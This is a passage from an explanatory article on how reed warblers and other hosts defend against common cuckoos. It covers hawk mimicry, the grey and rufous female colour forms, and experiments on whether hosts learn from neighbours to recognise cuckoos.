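# How cuckoo hosts learn from neighbours to recognise a parasite, and whether a parasite that varies its appearance defeats them

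## What do cuckoos do to reed warblers, and how do the warblers defend themselves?

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) is a brood parasite, which means it lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts, and leaves them to raise its young. Ornithologists have recorded more than a hundred host species, but each female tends to favour one and lays eggs that look more or less like that host's own. The reed warbler (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*), a small songbird that nests in reed beds and along reedy ditches, is one of the most common hosts in northern Europe.

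Adult male cuckoos are grey. Adult females are either grey and somewhat hawk-like or reddish-brown, and biologists still disagree about why both colours persist. One proposal is that they persist mainly because of how the warblers learn. Warblers learn from their neighbours to attack cuckoos, and if they learn to attack only the colour that their neighbours attacked, a female of the other colour may escape attack.

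Much of the evidence comes from Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, England, where the zoologist Nicholas Davies and his colleagues have studied both birds since 1985. Reed warblers there hold strips of reed only 11 to 35 metres long, so a pair can easily hear a disturbance in the next territory and visit it. Most of the remaining evidence concerns the great reed warbler (*Acrocephalus arundinaceus*), a larger and much more aggressive relative that cuckoos parasitise in central Europe.

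### From the cuckoo's watch to the empty nest

A female cuckoo watches hosts before she visits them. *Female-female aggression and male responses to the two colour morphs of female common cuckoos* (Moskát, Hauber and colleagues, 2020) reports that cuckoos around the Hungarian village of Apaj perch in the poplars and willows along irrigation channels to find great reed warblers and follow their breeding. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences and explains why cuckoos should be secretive* (Thorogood and Davies, 2016) points out that nests near trees and bushes on Wicken Fen are at higher risk because a cuckoo can hide in them.

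According to Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the female cuckoo usually arrives in the late afternoon, while the hosts are still laying their clutch. She removes one of their eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds. She lays about eight eggs in a season.

The timing makes sense given how warblers treat eggs that appear at other times. When Davies and a colleague put imitation cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests, the warblers rejected even well-matched eggs that appeared before they had begun laying their own. They also rejected well-matched eggs more often at dawn, when they lay, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away from the nest.

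It is less clear why the female cuckoo takes an egg. She apparently doesn't do it to keep the number of eggs the same, since the warblers in those experiments did not respond to an extra egg. In *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) filmed cuckoos laying in nests of the Oriental reed warbler in China. Laying took about 5.1 seconds when the cuckoo had eggs or a soft blue stick to bite, and 8.1 seconds in empty nests. They concluded that biting something helps the female lay faster, and that she removes an egg as a side effect. Cuckoos also laid faster when a host was present.

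According to *Fast and furious*, which analysed 168 filmed cases of parasitism at great reed warbler nests, hosts that spotted the female cuckoo attacked her 88% of the time. The attacks made her lay faster and leave at once, but seldom stopped her from laying.

The cuckoo's egg needs a day less incubation than the hosts' eggs, so it hatches first. The chick, naked and blind, then heaves the other eggs, and any chicks, over the rim of the nest. Davies says it starts within hours of hatching. Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009) note in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks of a Brood Parasite* that in the deep nests of great reed warblers it starts after about two days on average, and that the urge usually fades by the fifth day. They emptied some nests by hand so that the chick did not have to. Chicks that did the work themselves gained weight more slowly for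 several days, then caught up before they left the nest.

The hosts feed the chick for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks after it leaves, by which time it weighs six times as much as one of its foster parents. The warblers raise no young of their own from that nest.

### Attacking the adult, rejecting the egg

Reed warblers can attack the adult cuckoo before she lays, and if she lays anyway they can get rid of the egg. Once the egg hatches, they have no defence. Davies observes that even hosts that reject odd-looking eggs never reject a young common cuckoo, although its bright red mouth looks quite unlike their own nestlings' mouths.

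Reed warblers mob cuckoos near the nest, which means they approach the intruder, scold it and sometimes strike it. They scold hawks from a safe distance, and they stop attacking cuckoos once their own young have fledged and a cuckoo can no longer harm them. Songbirds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, show little aggression towards cuckoos. This contrast is good evidence that the hosts' aggression evolved in response to parasitism. Mobbing lowers a pair's risk of parasitism, but it also brings them close to a bird that might be a hawk.

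Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like and reject an egg that differs, either by ejecting it or by abandoning the clutch. To measure rejection, Thorogood and Davies placed one painted resin egg in each nest during laying and checked whether the pair were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete (*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, 2013). In 1985 and 1986 the warblers rejected 31 of 42 eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 1 of 25 that matched.

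Reed warblers accept most matching eggs, which need not be a failure, because trying to reject one can go wrong. Davies compares the two responses by counting the hosts' own surviving eggs. A pair that always accepts keeps four eggs if no cuckoo comes and none if one does. A pair that tries to reject a matching cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and ends with nothing. In the other 70% of cases, it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, so 2.5 remain of the three that the cuckoo left. It therefore averages 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. If no cuckoo came, the same pair would sometimes throw out its own eggs by mistake and would average about 3.6.

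If *p* is the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise, accepting yields 4(1 − *p*) and rejecting yields 1.75*p* + 3.6(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.19, so below 19% parasitism a pair with no other information does better to accept a matching egg. The parasitism rate at Wicken Fen was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986. Across Britain it was about 6%.

Reed warblers may also use the sight of a cuckoo at the nest as a cue to reject an egg. In 1985 and 1986, when researchers showed pairs a cuckoo dummy before adding a matching egg, the pairs rejected 9 of 23, compared with 1 in 25 without a dummy. If seeing the female can prompt hosts to inspect their eggs, a female they fail to recognise might escape egg rejection as well as the first defence. But the effect is not dependable. Thorogood and Davies could no longer detect it in 1997 or 2012, when cuckoos were scarcer. *Egg mimicry, not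 the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue* reports that, at 70 filmed great reed warbler nests, hosts that saw a real cuckoo were no more likely to reject her egg.

Pairs that mob cuckoos also do not seem more likely to reject an egg. In the 2016 experiments, Thorogood and Davies found that 2 of 10 pairs that mobbed a cuckoo dummy went on to reject an egg, as did 3 of 8 pairs that did not mob. Eighteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest link.

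### How researchers measure mobbing

Real cuckoos visit too rarely and too briefly for an experiment, so researchers use a stuffed, carved or printed dummy. At Wicken Fen they set it against the rim of the nest on the day the clutch is complete and wait for a warbler to come within a metre. They then count rasping calls and bill snaps for five minutes. These sounds correlate with close approaches, threat postures and direct attacks, so researchers use the count to measure the whole response. Observations of birds with coloured leg rings confirmed that the first to arrive are the nest's owners.

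A high mobbing count is weak evidence that reed warblers recognise cuckoos unless the same birds ignore something harmless. The usual control at Wicken Fen is a green wooden parrot with the same length and shape as the wooden cuckoo. Reed warblers rarely mob it. Researchers have also presented a jay, which robs nests, and a sparrowhawk, which kills adult birds, to check whether a change in mobbing is specific to cuckoos or extends to enemies in general.

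Testing great reed warblers requires a different method because they attack almost anything near the nest. Trnka and Grim (2013), in *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, put up two dummies at once, 80 centimetres apart, and counted physical strikes on each for one minute. Grey cuckoo dummies received about 32 strikes a minute, while the turtle dove dummies paired with them received between one and two. Because strikes and calls are different measures, comparing the strength of responses across studies is risky, though comparisons within a study are safer. Dummies also don't fly in, dodge or lay eggs, so the method measures only how hosts respond to a cuckoo that sits still.

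### Two colours of female

Grey females look much like the males, plain grey with a belly barred in black and white. Rufous females are cinnamon-brown with alternating dark and light bands on their feathers. Moskát and colleagues caught rufous females ranging from brownish to bright orange-red.

The difference between grey and rufous females is genetic. Merondun, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and genetic architecture of sex-limited polymorphism in cuckoos*, compared the genomes of 14 grey and 8 rufous females from one Hungarian population. Almost all the DNA variants associated with colour lay on the W chromosome, which only female birds carry. A daughter therefore inherits her colour from her mother, not her father. If one colour helps a female lay her eggs in host nests, her daughters inherit that advantage.

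The share of rufous females differs greatly from place to place. Trnka and Grim bring together four sites where researchers have tested hosts with dummies of both colours:

| Site | Host tested | Rufous share of females |
|---|---|---|
| England | Reed warbler | about 1% |
| Czech Republic | Great reed warbler | 10% |
| Slovakia | Great reed warbler | 40% |
| Hungary | Great reed warbler | 60% |

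The Slovak figure rests on eight birds, five grey and three rufous, which Trnka and Grim counted by their calls in 2012. Three out of eight is compatible with a true rufous share of anywhere from about 9% to 76%, although grey females were also more common in sightings from earlier years. The sites in the table also differ in host species. Only the English hosts are reed warblers, so comparing the site where rufous females are rarest with the site where they are most common also means comparing a mild host with a fierce one.

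### Mimicry, polymorphism, rarity and learning

Mimicry is a resemblance that evolved because it misleads another animal. For example, cuckoos lay speckled green eggs in reed warbler nests, and the warblers mostly accept these but often reject plain blue ones. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless or weaker species gains by looking like a dangerous one, as a hoverfly does with its wasp-like stripes. In aggressive mimicry, a harmful species gains by looking harmless, as an anglerfish does when it dangles a lure that resembles food. The grey cuckoo doesn't fit neatly into either category, because she is far less dangerous to an adult warbler than the sparrowhawk she resembles, but she uses the resemblance to destroy the warbler's brood.

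Polymorphism is the lasting presence of two or more distinct forms in one population of a species. Barn owls, for example, can be white or reddish. Cuckoos are polymorphic because adult females can be grey or rufous. A difference between grey males and rufous females would not be enough by itself, since it could be an ordinary difference between the sexes.

Under negative frequency-dependent selection, a form does better the rarer it is. Suppose most beetles in a wood are green, a few are brown, and birds learn to search for green ones. Brown beetles survive better and become more common, until the birds start to notice them too. They then lose their advantage, and neither colour replaces the other. Biologists also call this apostatic selection when the recognition of enemies or victims drives it, as here.

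Social learning is a change in behaviour that comes from observing others. Davies and Welbergen (2009), in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, found that reed warblers mobbed a cuckoo more strongly on their own territory after watching neighbours mob one. Social information is what a bird learns by watching others, as distinct from personal information, which it learns from its own encounters.

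### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

In 2012, Rose Thorogood and Davies combined these ideas to explain why cuckoos come in two colours. Thorogood argued in a University of Cambridge account at the time that the warblers' social learning is so specific that it favours cuckoos with an alternative disguise. The argument has five parts, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

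1. Looking like a hawk deters hosts. Some warblers take a grey cuckoo for a sparrowhawk and keep away, which leaves her free to lay.
2. Hosts learn from their neighbours to see through the disguise. A pair that has watched others mob a cuckoo becomes readier to mob one at its own nest.
3. That learning is specific to one colour. After a lesson about grey cuckoos, warblers respond no more strongly than before to a rufous one.
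4. The rarer colour therefore gets into more nests. This is a claim about living females, and a dummy cannot settle it. When Honza, Štětková and colleagues (2024), in *Host nest defence does not act as selective agent against plumage polymorphism in brood parasites*, filmed cuckoos at Czech great reed warbler nests, they found no significant difference between the colours in access to the nest.
5. This advantage keeps both colours in the population. For that, it is not enough that rufous females do well. Their advantage has to shrink as they become common and eventually reverse, or they would simply replace the grey ones. The hosts also have to be the cause. Merondun and colleagues mention another candidate, harassment by male cuckoos, which could favour the rarer colour even if warblers treated both alike.

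## Does looking like a hawk protect a cuckoo?

The 2012 hypothesis is based on the claim that some warblers avoid a grey female cuckoo because she looks like a sparrowhawk. The two birds do look alike, with long bodies, wings and tails, dark backs, barred underparts and yellow eyes. According to Yong's *Cuckoos mimic hawks to fool small birds*, Pliny believed that cuckoos turned into hawks for the winter, an idea Aristotle had already dismissed because cuckoos lack talons and a hooked beak.

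Cuckoos might look like hawks for reasons unrelated to their hosts. Cuckoos and sparrowhawks both watch from perches and then glide in, so each could have evolved a dark back and a barred front as camouflage. The likeness might also stop hawks from attacking cuckoos. But two comparisons between species suggest a link with brood parasitism. *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites* (2021), a review by Jenny York, notes that parasitic cuckoos are more likely to look like birds of prey than cuckoos that raise their own young, and that the likeness seems to have evolved after parasitism did. Thanh-Lan Gluckman found that cuckoos' plumage patterns match those of birds of prey in the same region but not elsewhere (University of Cambridge, *Cuckoos impersonate hawks by matching their outfits*). Camouflage could still account for some of this, since birds that hide in the same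 vegetation may need similar patterns.

### Tits at a feeder

In *Cuckoo-hawk mimicry?* (2008), Davies and Justin Welbergen tested great tits and blue tits. Sparrowhawks hunt both species, but cuckoos in Europe do not normally parasitise either because tits nest in holes.

The researchers tested tits, which are not hosts, because a host's reaction is hard to interpret. A reed warbler that keeps away from a cuckoo may have mistaken her for a hawk, or it may be wary of cuckoos. If it attacks, its species may have evolved to see through a disguise that fools other birds. Tits have no reason to recognise or fear cuckoos, so if a cuckoo alarms them, it is probably because she looks like something else.

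Davies and Welbergen set up peanut feeders at three sites around Cambridge and placed a stuffed sparrowhawk, cuckoo, collared dove or teal nearby for five minutes at a time. They included the teal, a small duck that never visits feeders, to check whether tits avoid anything unfamiliar. The tits did not, as many came while the teal was there and stayed for about a minute on average. No tit approached while the hawk was there, and only one approached while the cuckoo was there, leaving within 30 seconds. The others gave alarm calls and retreated to high perches several metres away. Tits were still slower to return after the researchers removed the hawk or the cuckoo.

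The researchers pinned white silk over the underparts of the hawk, cuckoo and dove, and drew black bars on some of the pieces, to find out which feature caused the alarm. Tits treated the barred cuckoo like a hawk and the plain cuckoo like a dove. The hawk alarmed them with or without bars, and the dove caused little alarm either way, although Yong reports that a barred dove kept more tits off the feeder than a plain one.

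Bars therefore seem to make the difference only on a bird that already has roughly the shape of a hawk, and a real hawk has other features that distinguish it. Davies argues that such a rough likeness works because stopping to check for talons is too dangerous for a small bird. But a mistake is more serious for a warbler, which may lose its whole brood if it leaves its nest to a cuckoo, than for a tit, which loses only a little food by leaving a feeder. The feeder experiment shows that small birds can mistake a cuckoo for a hawk, but not whether hosts do so at the nest.

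### Reed warblers at the nest

In *A parasite in wolf's clothing* (2011), Welbergen and Davies presented reed warblers with stuffed cuckoos that had either barred or unbarred underparts. The warblers were more reluctant to approach and mob the barred ones. The dummies differed only in their underparts, so the barring must have caused their reluctance.

But the disguise is far from complete. York's review, which draws partly on the same work, reports that hosts mobbed cuckoos about three times as intensely as hawks.

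Both results matter for the hypothesis about the two colours. If barring did not make reed warblers hesitate, a grey female would gain nothing at their nests by looking like a hawk. If reed warblers could not tell cuckoos from hawks at all, one that learned from its neighbours to attack cuckoos would also become more willing to attack hawks, which could get it killed. Reed warblers can tell the two apart, but not reliably enough to ignore the danger of a mistake. Signal detection theory is about weighing false alarms against missed threats.

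The 2011 experiment did not measure whether barred cuckoos lay in more nests. Welbergen and Davies infer that they do, because less mobbing should make a nest easier to reach. Two findings in York's review offer some support. Reed warblers that defend their nests most noisily suffer the least parasitism, and hosts sometimes injure or kill a cuckoo. The first finding is only a correlation, though, and noisy pairs may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

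### The female's call

Female cuckoos are secretive, yet they often give a loud chuckling call, a rapid "kwik-kwik-kwik", just after laying. People can easily tell it from a sparrowhawk's call, but the two are similar in pitch and pace. York and Davies proposed in *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy* (2017) that the call makes hosts look out for a hawk instead of checking their eggs.

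York and Davies first placed a speaker five metres from each of 24 reed warbler nests and played four calls ten minutes apart: a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a collared dove. An incubating warbler sits low in the nest, so the researchers counted it as vigilant if it stretched its neck and peered over the rim for more than a second. The female cuckoo's call made warblers vigilant about as often as the hawk's did. The male's familiar "cuck-oo" had no more effect than the dove's call. Sixty tits at feeders, each played one of the four calls, showed the same pattern.

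The next experiment tested whether the call protects the cuckoo's egg. At 72 nests, York and Davies painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, put a wooden grey cuckoo on the nest, and played one of the four calls after a warbler returned. A day later they checked whether the brown egg was still there.

| Call | Pairs that kept the brown egg |
|---|---|
| Female cuckoo | 13 of 17 |
| Sparrowhawk | 13 of 18 |
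| Male cuckoo | 6 of 17 |
| Collared dove | 6 of 18 |

After three days, the overall difference between the four calls was just short of statistical significance, but warblers were still more than twice as likely to have kept the egg after a female cuckoo's call as after a male's. The call may therefore work partly by delaying rejection. York and Davies also used plain brown eggs because reed warblers now rarely reject well-matched ones, so the call can do little for a female whose egg the hosts would have accepted without it.

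The calls did not change mobbing. Across all the calls, 44 of the 72 pairs mobbed the wooden cuckoo and 28 did not. This split suggests that the threefold difference between cuckoos and hawks is an average over pairs that attack cuckoos hard and pairs that stay away. The female cuckoo's call does reduce mobbing in great reed warblers, according to York's review.

It is less certain that hosts mistake the call for a hawk's. The tits' reaction is evidence for this, since tits have no reason to fear a cuckoo. The warblers' response to the brown egg is also evidence, because a warbler that recognised the call as a cuckoo's should, if anything, have been more likely to reject the egg. But three later studies complicate this interpretation.

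Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played the same kinds of call to Oriental reed warblers in two Chinese wetlands. In both places, the female cuckoo's call drove more birds off the nest than the male's or a dove's. In one of them, though, the sparrowhawk's call, which the female cuckoo's supposedly imitates, had no more effect than the dove's. They suggest that the rapid rhythm of the female cuckoo's call is alarming in itself. However, they used a slower type of sparrowhawk call than York and Davies did, which may explain the difference.

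Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, looked at how birds react as well as whether they do. The red-backed shrike is a former host that cuckoos now seldom use. At 62 nests in Poland, how often shrikes reacted did not differ significantly between cuckoo and sparrowhawk calls. But they tended to approach the speaker after a cuckoo's call and to hide after a hawk's, and they looked up at the sky only for the hawk. On migration in Cyprus, where a cuckoo is no threat to them, 92% reacted to the hawk and 26% to the cuckoo, not significantly more than to a dove. A bird can therefore be equally alert to two calls without confusing them, which weakens the evidence from York and Davies's vigilance counts but does not explain why reed warblers kept more brown eggs.

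The female cuckoo's call also attracts male cuckoos. Yan and Liang (2025), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Are More Effective at Attracting Breeding Male Cuckoos*, played calls beside a printed grey cuckoo in Chinese reed beds. The female's call drew 35 male cuckoos, compared with 14 for the male's. It also drew 16 warblers of two species, compared with 2, which would be odd if warblers mistook it for a hawk's call. Most of these were black-browed reed warblers, which cuckoos rarely parasitise. The call may have evolved for communication between cuckoos and only later become useful at the nest, a possibility York also raises.

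### Hosts that attack anyway

Other hosts attack cuckoos despite the likeness, some because they recognise cuckoos and some because they are not afraid of hawks either.

Oriental reed warblers appear to recognise cuckoos despite their resemblance to hawks. In *Hawk mimicry does not reduce attacks of cuckoos by highly aggressive hosts* (2018), Ma, Yang and Liang presented the warblers with dummies of a cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a dove, singly and in pairs. The warblers attacked cuckoos strongly, but the hawk deterred them from mobbing. Trnka and Grim found that great reed warblers also tell grey cuckoos from sparrowhawks.

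Red-backed shrikes also tell cuckoos from hawks. Krausová, Veselý and colleagues (2022), in *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, placed one cloth dummy a metre from each of 88 Czech nests and watched for ten minutes. Almost 60% of pairs attacked the cuckoo. They attacked the sparrowhawk no more often than a harmless dove, and mostly flew over the hawk and gave alarm calls. There had been no sign of cuckoo parasitism in the area for 20 years, so shrikes do not seem to need recent experience of cuckoos to recognise one.

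The disguise may work better than these experiments suggest. A shrike with ten minutes to study a motionless dummy may notice details it would miss on a real cuckoo, which moves and is gone within seconds. York adds that a live female combines hawk-like plumage, flight and calls, which researchers usually test one at a time.

Fork-tailed drongos, African songbirds that readily attack hawks, are almost the only host of the African cuckoo, a close relative of the common cuckoo with the same barred front. In *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023) put printed dummies of an African cuckoo, a little sparrowhawk and a dove near 93 drongo nests in Zambia. The drongos dived at the cuckoo and the hawk about equally and largely ignored the dove, behaviour that lack of time cannot explain. The experiment was large enough that it would almost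 certainly have revealed a difference between responses to the cuckoo and the hawk like the one found in similar experiments on other hosts.

Attwood and colleagues suspect that drongos treat hawks as cuckoos, rather than the reverse. Cuckoos threaten a nest only early on, while predators still threaten the chicks. After the egg stage, drongos attacked both the cuckoo and hawk dummies less, but attacked a rubber snake much more. The evidence is not decisive, because the researchers showed the snake and the cuckoo in different years, and attacks on the hawk fell less clearly in the year they showed the snake.

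African cuckoos may put up with these attacks because their chicks do well in drongo nests. Attwood and colleagues estimate that about 20% of drongo nests survive to fledging, compared with 14% for tchagras and 10% for bulbuls, two kinds of songbird that nest in similar places. But they found no sign that the more aggressive drongo pairs lost fewer nests. Adult African cuckoos have no rufous form, and Attwood and colleagues suggest that a second colour brings little benefit when hosts do not distinguish cuckoos from hawks. This fits the 2012 hypothesis, but one species without a rufous form is weak evidence for it.

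Hosts may react differently partly because hawks are more dangerous to some than to others. According to *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, by Trnka, Prokop and Grim (2012), a survey of 85,256 sparrowhawk prey items from Central Europe included no *Acrocephalus* warblers, the group that includes both reed warblers and great reed warblers. Sparrowhawks do catch these warblers in England, so English reed warblers have more reason than great reed warblers in Slovakia to hesitate in front of a barred bird. Drongos fit this explanation less well, because little sparrowhawks sometimes kill them.

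### When the likeness is a cost

Looking like a hawk could make things worse for a cuckoo where birds attack hawks. *Rarely parasitized and unparasitized species mob and alarm call to cuckoos* (Lyon and Gilbert 2013) reports two sightings of groups of barn swallows mobbing a grey cuckoo on the Swedish island of Öland, outside the breeding season. Cuckoos hardly ever use swallows as hosts, so Lyon and Gilbert conclude that the swallows mistook the cuckoos for sparrowhawks. In California, where common cuckoos do not normally occur, a stray one repeatedly set off alarm calls from bushtits, small songbirds that could not have had any history with cuckoos.

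In Scientific American's *Faux Hawk*, the zoologist Stephen Rothstein had suggested, almost to the contrary, that looking like a hawk might spare cuckoos the attention of birds they do not parasitise, which could otherwise alert the hosts. The swallows show that it does not always do so. But two incidents and one stray bird cannot establish how often looking like a hawk harms cuckoos in this way. Sulej and colleagues also list barn swallows among the species that can tell cuckoos from sparrowhawks, so the swallows on Öland may not have mistaken a cuckoo for a hawk.

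If the cost is real, it offers another explanation for why some females are rufous. York points out that a female who looks less like a hawk might escape some of the mobbing that hawks attract. That benefit would depend on how readily local birds attack hawks, and would not require warblers to learn from their neighbours.

### Is it Batesian mimicry?

Welbergen and Davies call adult cuckoos Batesian mimics, since hosts could safely attack them, and call the eggs and chicks aggressive mimics.

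York objects to the label for adults on two grounds. One is that a hawk's barring is not a signal, which biologists define as a feature that evolved to influence whoever perceives it, as a wasp's stripes warn off predators. A hawk's bars help to hide it and inform other animals only as a by-product, which makes them a cue. Mimicry in the conventional sense copies a signal, but York acknowledges that biologists also describe mimicry of cues, so this objection is partly about convention. The female cuckoo's call differs because hawks use their calls to signal to their mates, and small birds overhear them.

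York's other objection is that a Batesian mimic should harm the species it resembles. Hoverflies can harm wasps, because a bird that has eaten a few striped flies may then try a wasp. Cuckoos seem unlikely to harm hawks in a similar way, because if meeting cuckoos makes small birds less afraid of hawk-like shapes, hawks should find those birds easier to catch. York therefore prefers the broader term "adaptive resemblance".

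Attwood and colleagues point out that the adult cuckoo's disguise could also work as aggressive mimicry. A hawk does not lay eggs in other birds' nests, so hosts that take a cuckoo for a hawk have no reason to check their clutch, even if they attack her. Researchers would then need to test whether hosts reject fewer eggs, not whether they mob less. To examine this, Attwood and colleagues recorded how long drongos spent at the nest and how often they looked at their eggs, but neither measure differed between the cuckoo and the dove, so the team could not draw a conclusion.

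The label also affects what we should expect to evolve. A species that is harmed by its mimics benefits from becoming easier to tell apart from them. If York is right that cuckoos don't harm hawks, hawks are under no such pressure to change, and the disguise will weaken only if hosts get better at recognising cuckoos.

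## Do reed warblers learn to attack cuckoos by watching their neighbours?

Hosts can get better at recognising cuckoos over many generations, through natural selection, or within a single season, through learning. Davies told The Naked Scientists' *Planet Earth* that neighbours quickly fly over to see what a calling warbler is mobbing, which gives reed warblers plenty of chances to learn from each other. *Reed warblers discriminate cuckoos from sparrowhawks* describes playback experiments in which mobbing calls attracted more neighbours than control calls did, and faster calling attracted more still. The calls probably have another purpose besides recruiting help, since warblers kept calling after neighbours had arrived and sometimes chased those neighbours away.

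A neighbour can tell from the calls how urgent the threat to a nest is, but not what the threat is, because reed warblers also give rasps and bill snaps to other intruders, though much less often than to cuckoos. The neighbour has to go and look to identify the intruder. If the warblers learn from what they see, their learning could be specific to the colour of the cuckoo they saw.

### The neighbour experiment

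In 2009, Davies and Welbergen tested whether these visits change what a warbler does at its own nest. They measured how strongly a pair mobbed a cuckoo dummy and a parrot dummy at its nest. They then got the neighbours on the next territory to mob either a cuckoo or a parrot, and afterwards tested the first pair at its own nest again.

| What the neighbours mobbed | Focal pair's mobbing of a cuckoo | Focal pair's mobbing of a parrot |
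|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo | Increased | No change |
| Parrot | No change | No change |

In their 2016 experiments, Thorogood and Davies staged the mobbing by putting a dummy on a neighbour's territory, less than 40 metres from the focal nest, and playing recorded rasps and bill snaps beside it for ten minutes, which was long enough to bring the focal pair over. The neighbours came to their nest as soon as the playback began and hopped about near it. The researchers then waited at least two hours before any test at the focal pair's own nest.

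Without the other three results, the increase in the top left of the table would be weak evidence that reed warblers learn from their neighbours. Reed warblers sometimes mob a cuckoo dummy harder the second time they see it, even if they have learned nothing from neighbours in between. But the pairs that watched a parrot being mobbed also saw the cuckoo twice and did not mob it harder, so repetition cannot explain the increase. A general rise in aggression cannot explain it either, because pairs that had watched neighbours mob a cuckoo treated the parrot as before.

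The parrot version also shows that neighbours' mobbing alone does not make warblers mob more. After hearing neighbours mob a parrot, warblers did not mob the cuckoo more, as they should have if the sound of mobbing simply put them on guard against cuckoos. They also did not start to mob parrots, as they should have if they copied whatever their neighbours did.

These last two conclusions depend on how convincing the parrot mobbing was. Reed warblers rarely mob parrots, so researchers have to play mobbing calls from a speaker, and the pair being tested might notice that the live neighbours are not very agitated. Thorogood and Davies think the playback probably drowned out the neighbours' own calls in their experiments, but they could not rule out that the neighbours' displays and movements had an effect. They also point out that warblers that see neighbours mob a cuckoo do not always mob more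 themselves.

### Do the warblers learn what a cuckoo is, or that one is nearby?

Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, point out that the 2009 result has two possible explanations. A warbler may learn from its neighbours that cuckoos are enemies, or it may already know this and learn only that there is a cuckoo in the area.

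A small calculation shows why mobbing counts cannot separate the two. Suppose a warbler sees a barred grey bird at its nest and has to judge whether it is a cuckoo or a sparrowhawk. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a cuckoo are

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence.

Before a warbler looks at a bird, the odds that it is a cuckoo rather than a hawk depend on how common the warbler thinks cuckoos are nearby. The strength of the evidence from the bird's appearance is how many times more likely a cuckoo is than a hawk to look that way.

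If a warbler starts by treating hawks as four times as likely as cuckoos, the odds that a bird is a cuckoo are 1 to 4 before it looks. If it isn't very good at telling the two apart, seeing a cuckoo might only double those odds, and seeing a hawk might only halve them. When a cuckoo comes, the odds would then be ¼ × 2 = ½, a probability of one third.

Watching neighbours could change either a warbler's estimate of how common cuckoos are or its ability to tell them from hawks. If it concludes that cuckoos are as common as hawks, the odds that a bird is a cuckoo become 1 × 2 = 2. If it instead learns to tell the two apart better, so that appearance favours a cuckoo by 8 to 1, the odds become ¼ × 8 = 2. In both cases, the probability that the bird is a cuckoo is two thirds.

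| | Probability it assigns to "cuckoo" when a cuckoo comes | Probability it assigns to "cuckoo" when a hawk comes |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching the neighbours | 33% | 11% |
| After, if it raises its estimate of local risk | 67% | 33% |
| After, if it learns to tell the two apart | 67% | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A warbler that has only come to expect more cuckoos should also become readier to attack hawks, while one that has learned to recognise cuckoos should not. Its response to a parrot cannot distinguish these explanations, because a parrot looks like neither bird. Colour can also be used as a test. If a warbler already knew both colour forms of the female cuckoo and now only expects more cuckoos, it should respond more strongly to both forms.

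Reed warblers adjust their defences to risk. Welbergen told Scientific American that pairs with riskier nests were more likely to mob. When the neighbour experiment came out, he said the warblers use social information to "fine-tune their defences to the nature of the local threat", which sounds more like adjusting an existing defence than learning one from scratch.

The warblers were wild adults with territories of their own. Between 33% and 52% of adult reed warblers survive from one year to the next, so in a stable population between a third and a half of the adults in any season were already adults the season before. Many of them will have seen a cuckoo, or watched a neighbour mob one, before researchers showed them a dummy. The same University of Cambridge announcement therefore goes too far in calling the birds inexperienced, and *Social learning and culture in birds* (Aplin, Crates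 and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in calling them naive. If a bird with earlier experience mobs more after a staged lesson, nobody can tell whether it learned from the lesson or was reminded of what it already knew.

Thorogood and Davies still left the question open in 2016. They suggested that social information may simply make warblers more certain that a hawk-like bird in the area is a cuckoo, or may help naive hosts learn to tell cuckoos from hawks.

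### Hosts that had never met a cuckoo

To test whether a host can learn from others to recognise a cuckoo, researchers need birds that have never met one. They found such birds among superb fairy-wrens, ten-gram Australian songbirds that live in groups of a breeding female, a dominant male and up to five male helpers. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is their main parasite, and the shining bronze-cuckoo occasionally parasitises them.

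Langmore and colleagues compared fairy-wrens at four sites around Canberra, all within a circle 3.5 kilometres in radius. Two sites were woodland reserves where cuckoos regularly parasitised the wrens. At one of these, 45% of nests held a cuckoo's egg in the season of the first tests. The other two were a botanic garden and a university campus, whose landscaped grounds cuckoos mostly avoid.

The researchers put a freeze-dried shining bronze-cuckoo in a wire cage two metres from each nest and recorded the group's behaviour for five minutes after the first bird came close. At another time they did the same with a honeyeater, a harmless bird of similar size. They tested 32 groups. In the woodland, whole groups typically mobbed the cuckoo, crawling over the cage and calling almost constantly. Most groups in the garden and on the campus reacted little and treated the cuckoo much like the honeyeater.

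Genetic differences are unlikely to explain the contrast over such short distances. The garden and the campus border on woodland where cuckoos breed, and young females move an average of 940 metres from where they hatched, so genes should mix between the sites. Experience is a more likely explanation. But as with the reed warblers, the birds in the garden might have recognised the cuckoo and not attacked because cuckoos were no threat there.

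Langmore and colleagues had two answers to it. One is that a fairy-wren has little reason to avoid mobbing bronze-cuckoos. They don't look like hawks and are smaller than any predatory bird in the area, so mobbing one does not carry the danger that a reed warbler faces.

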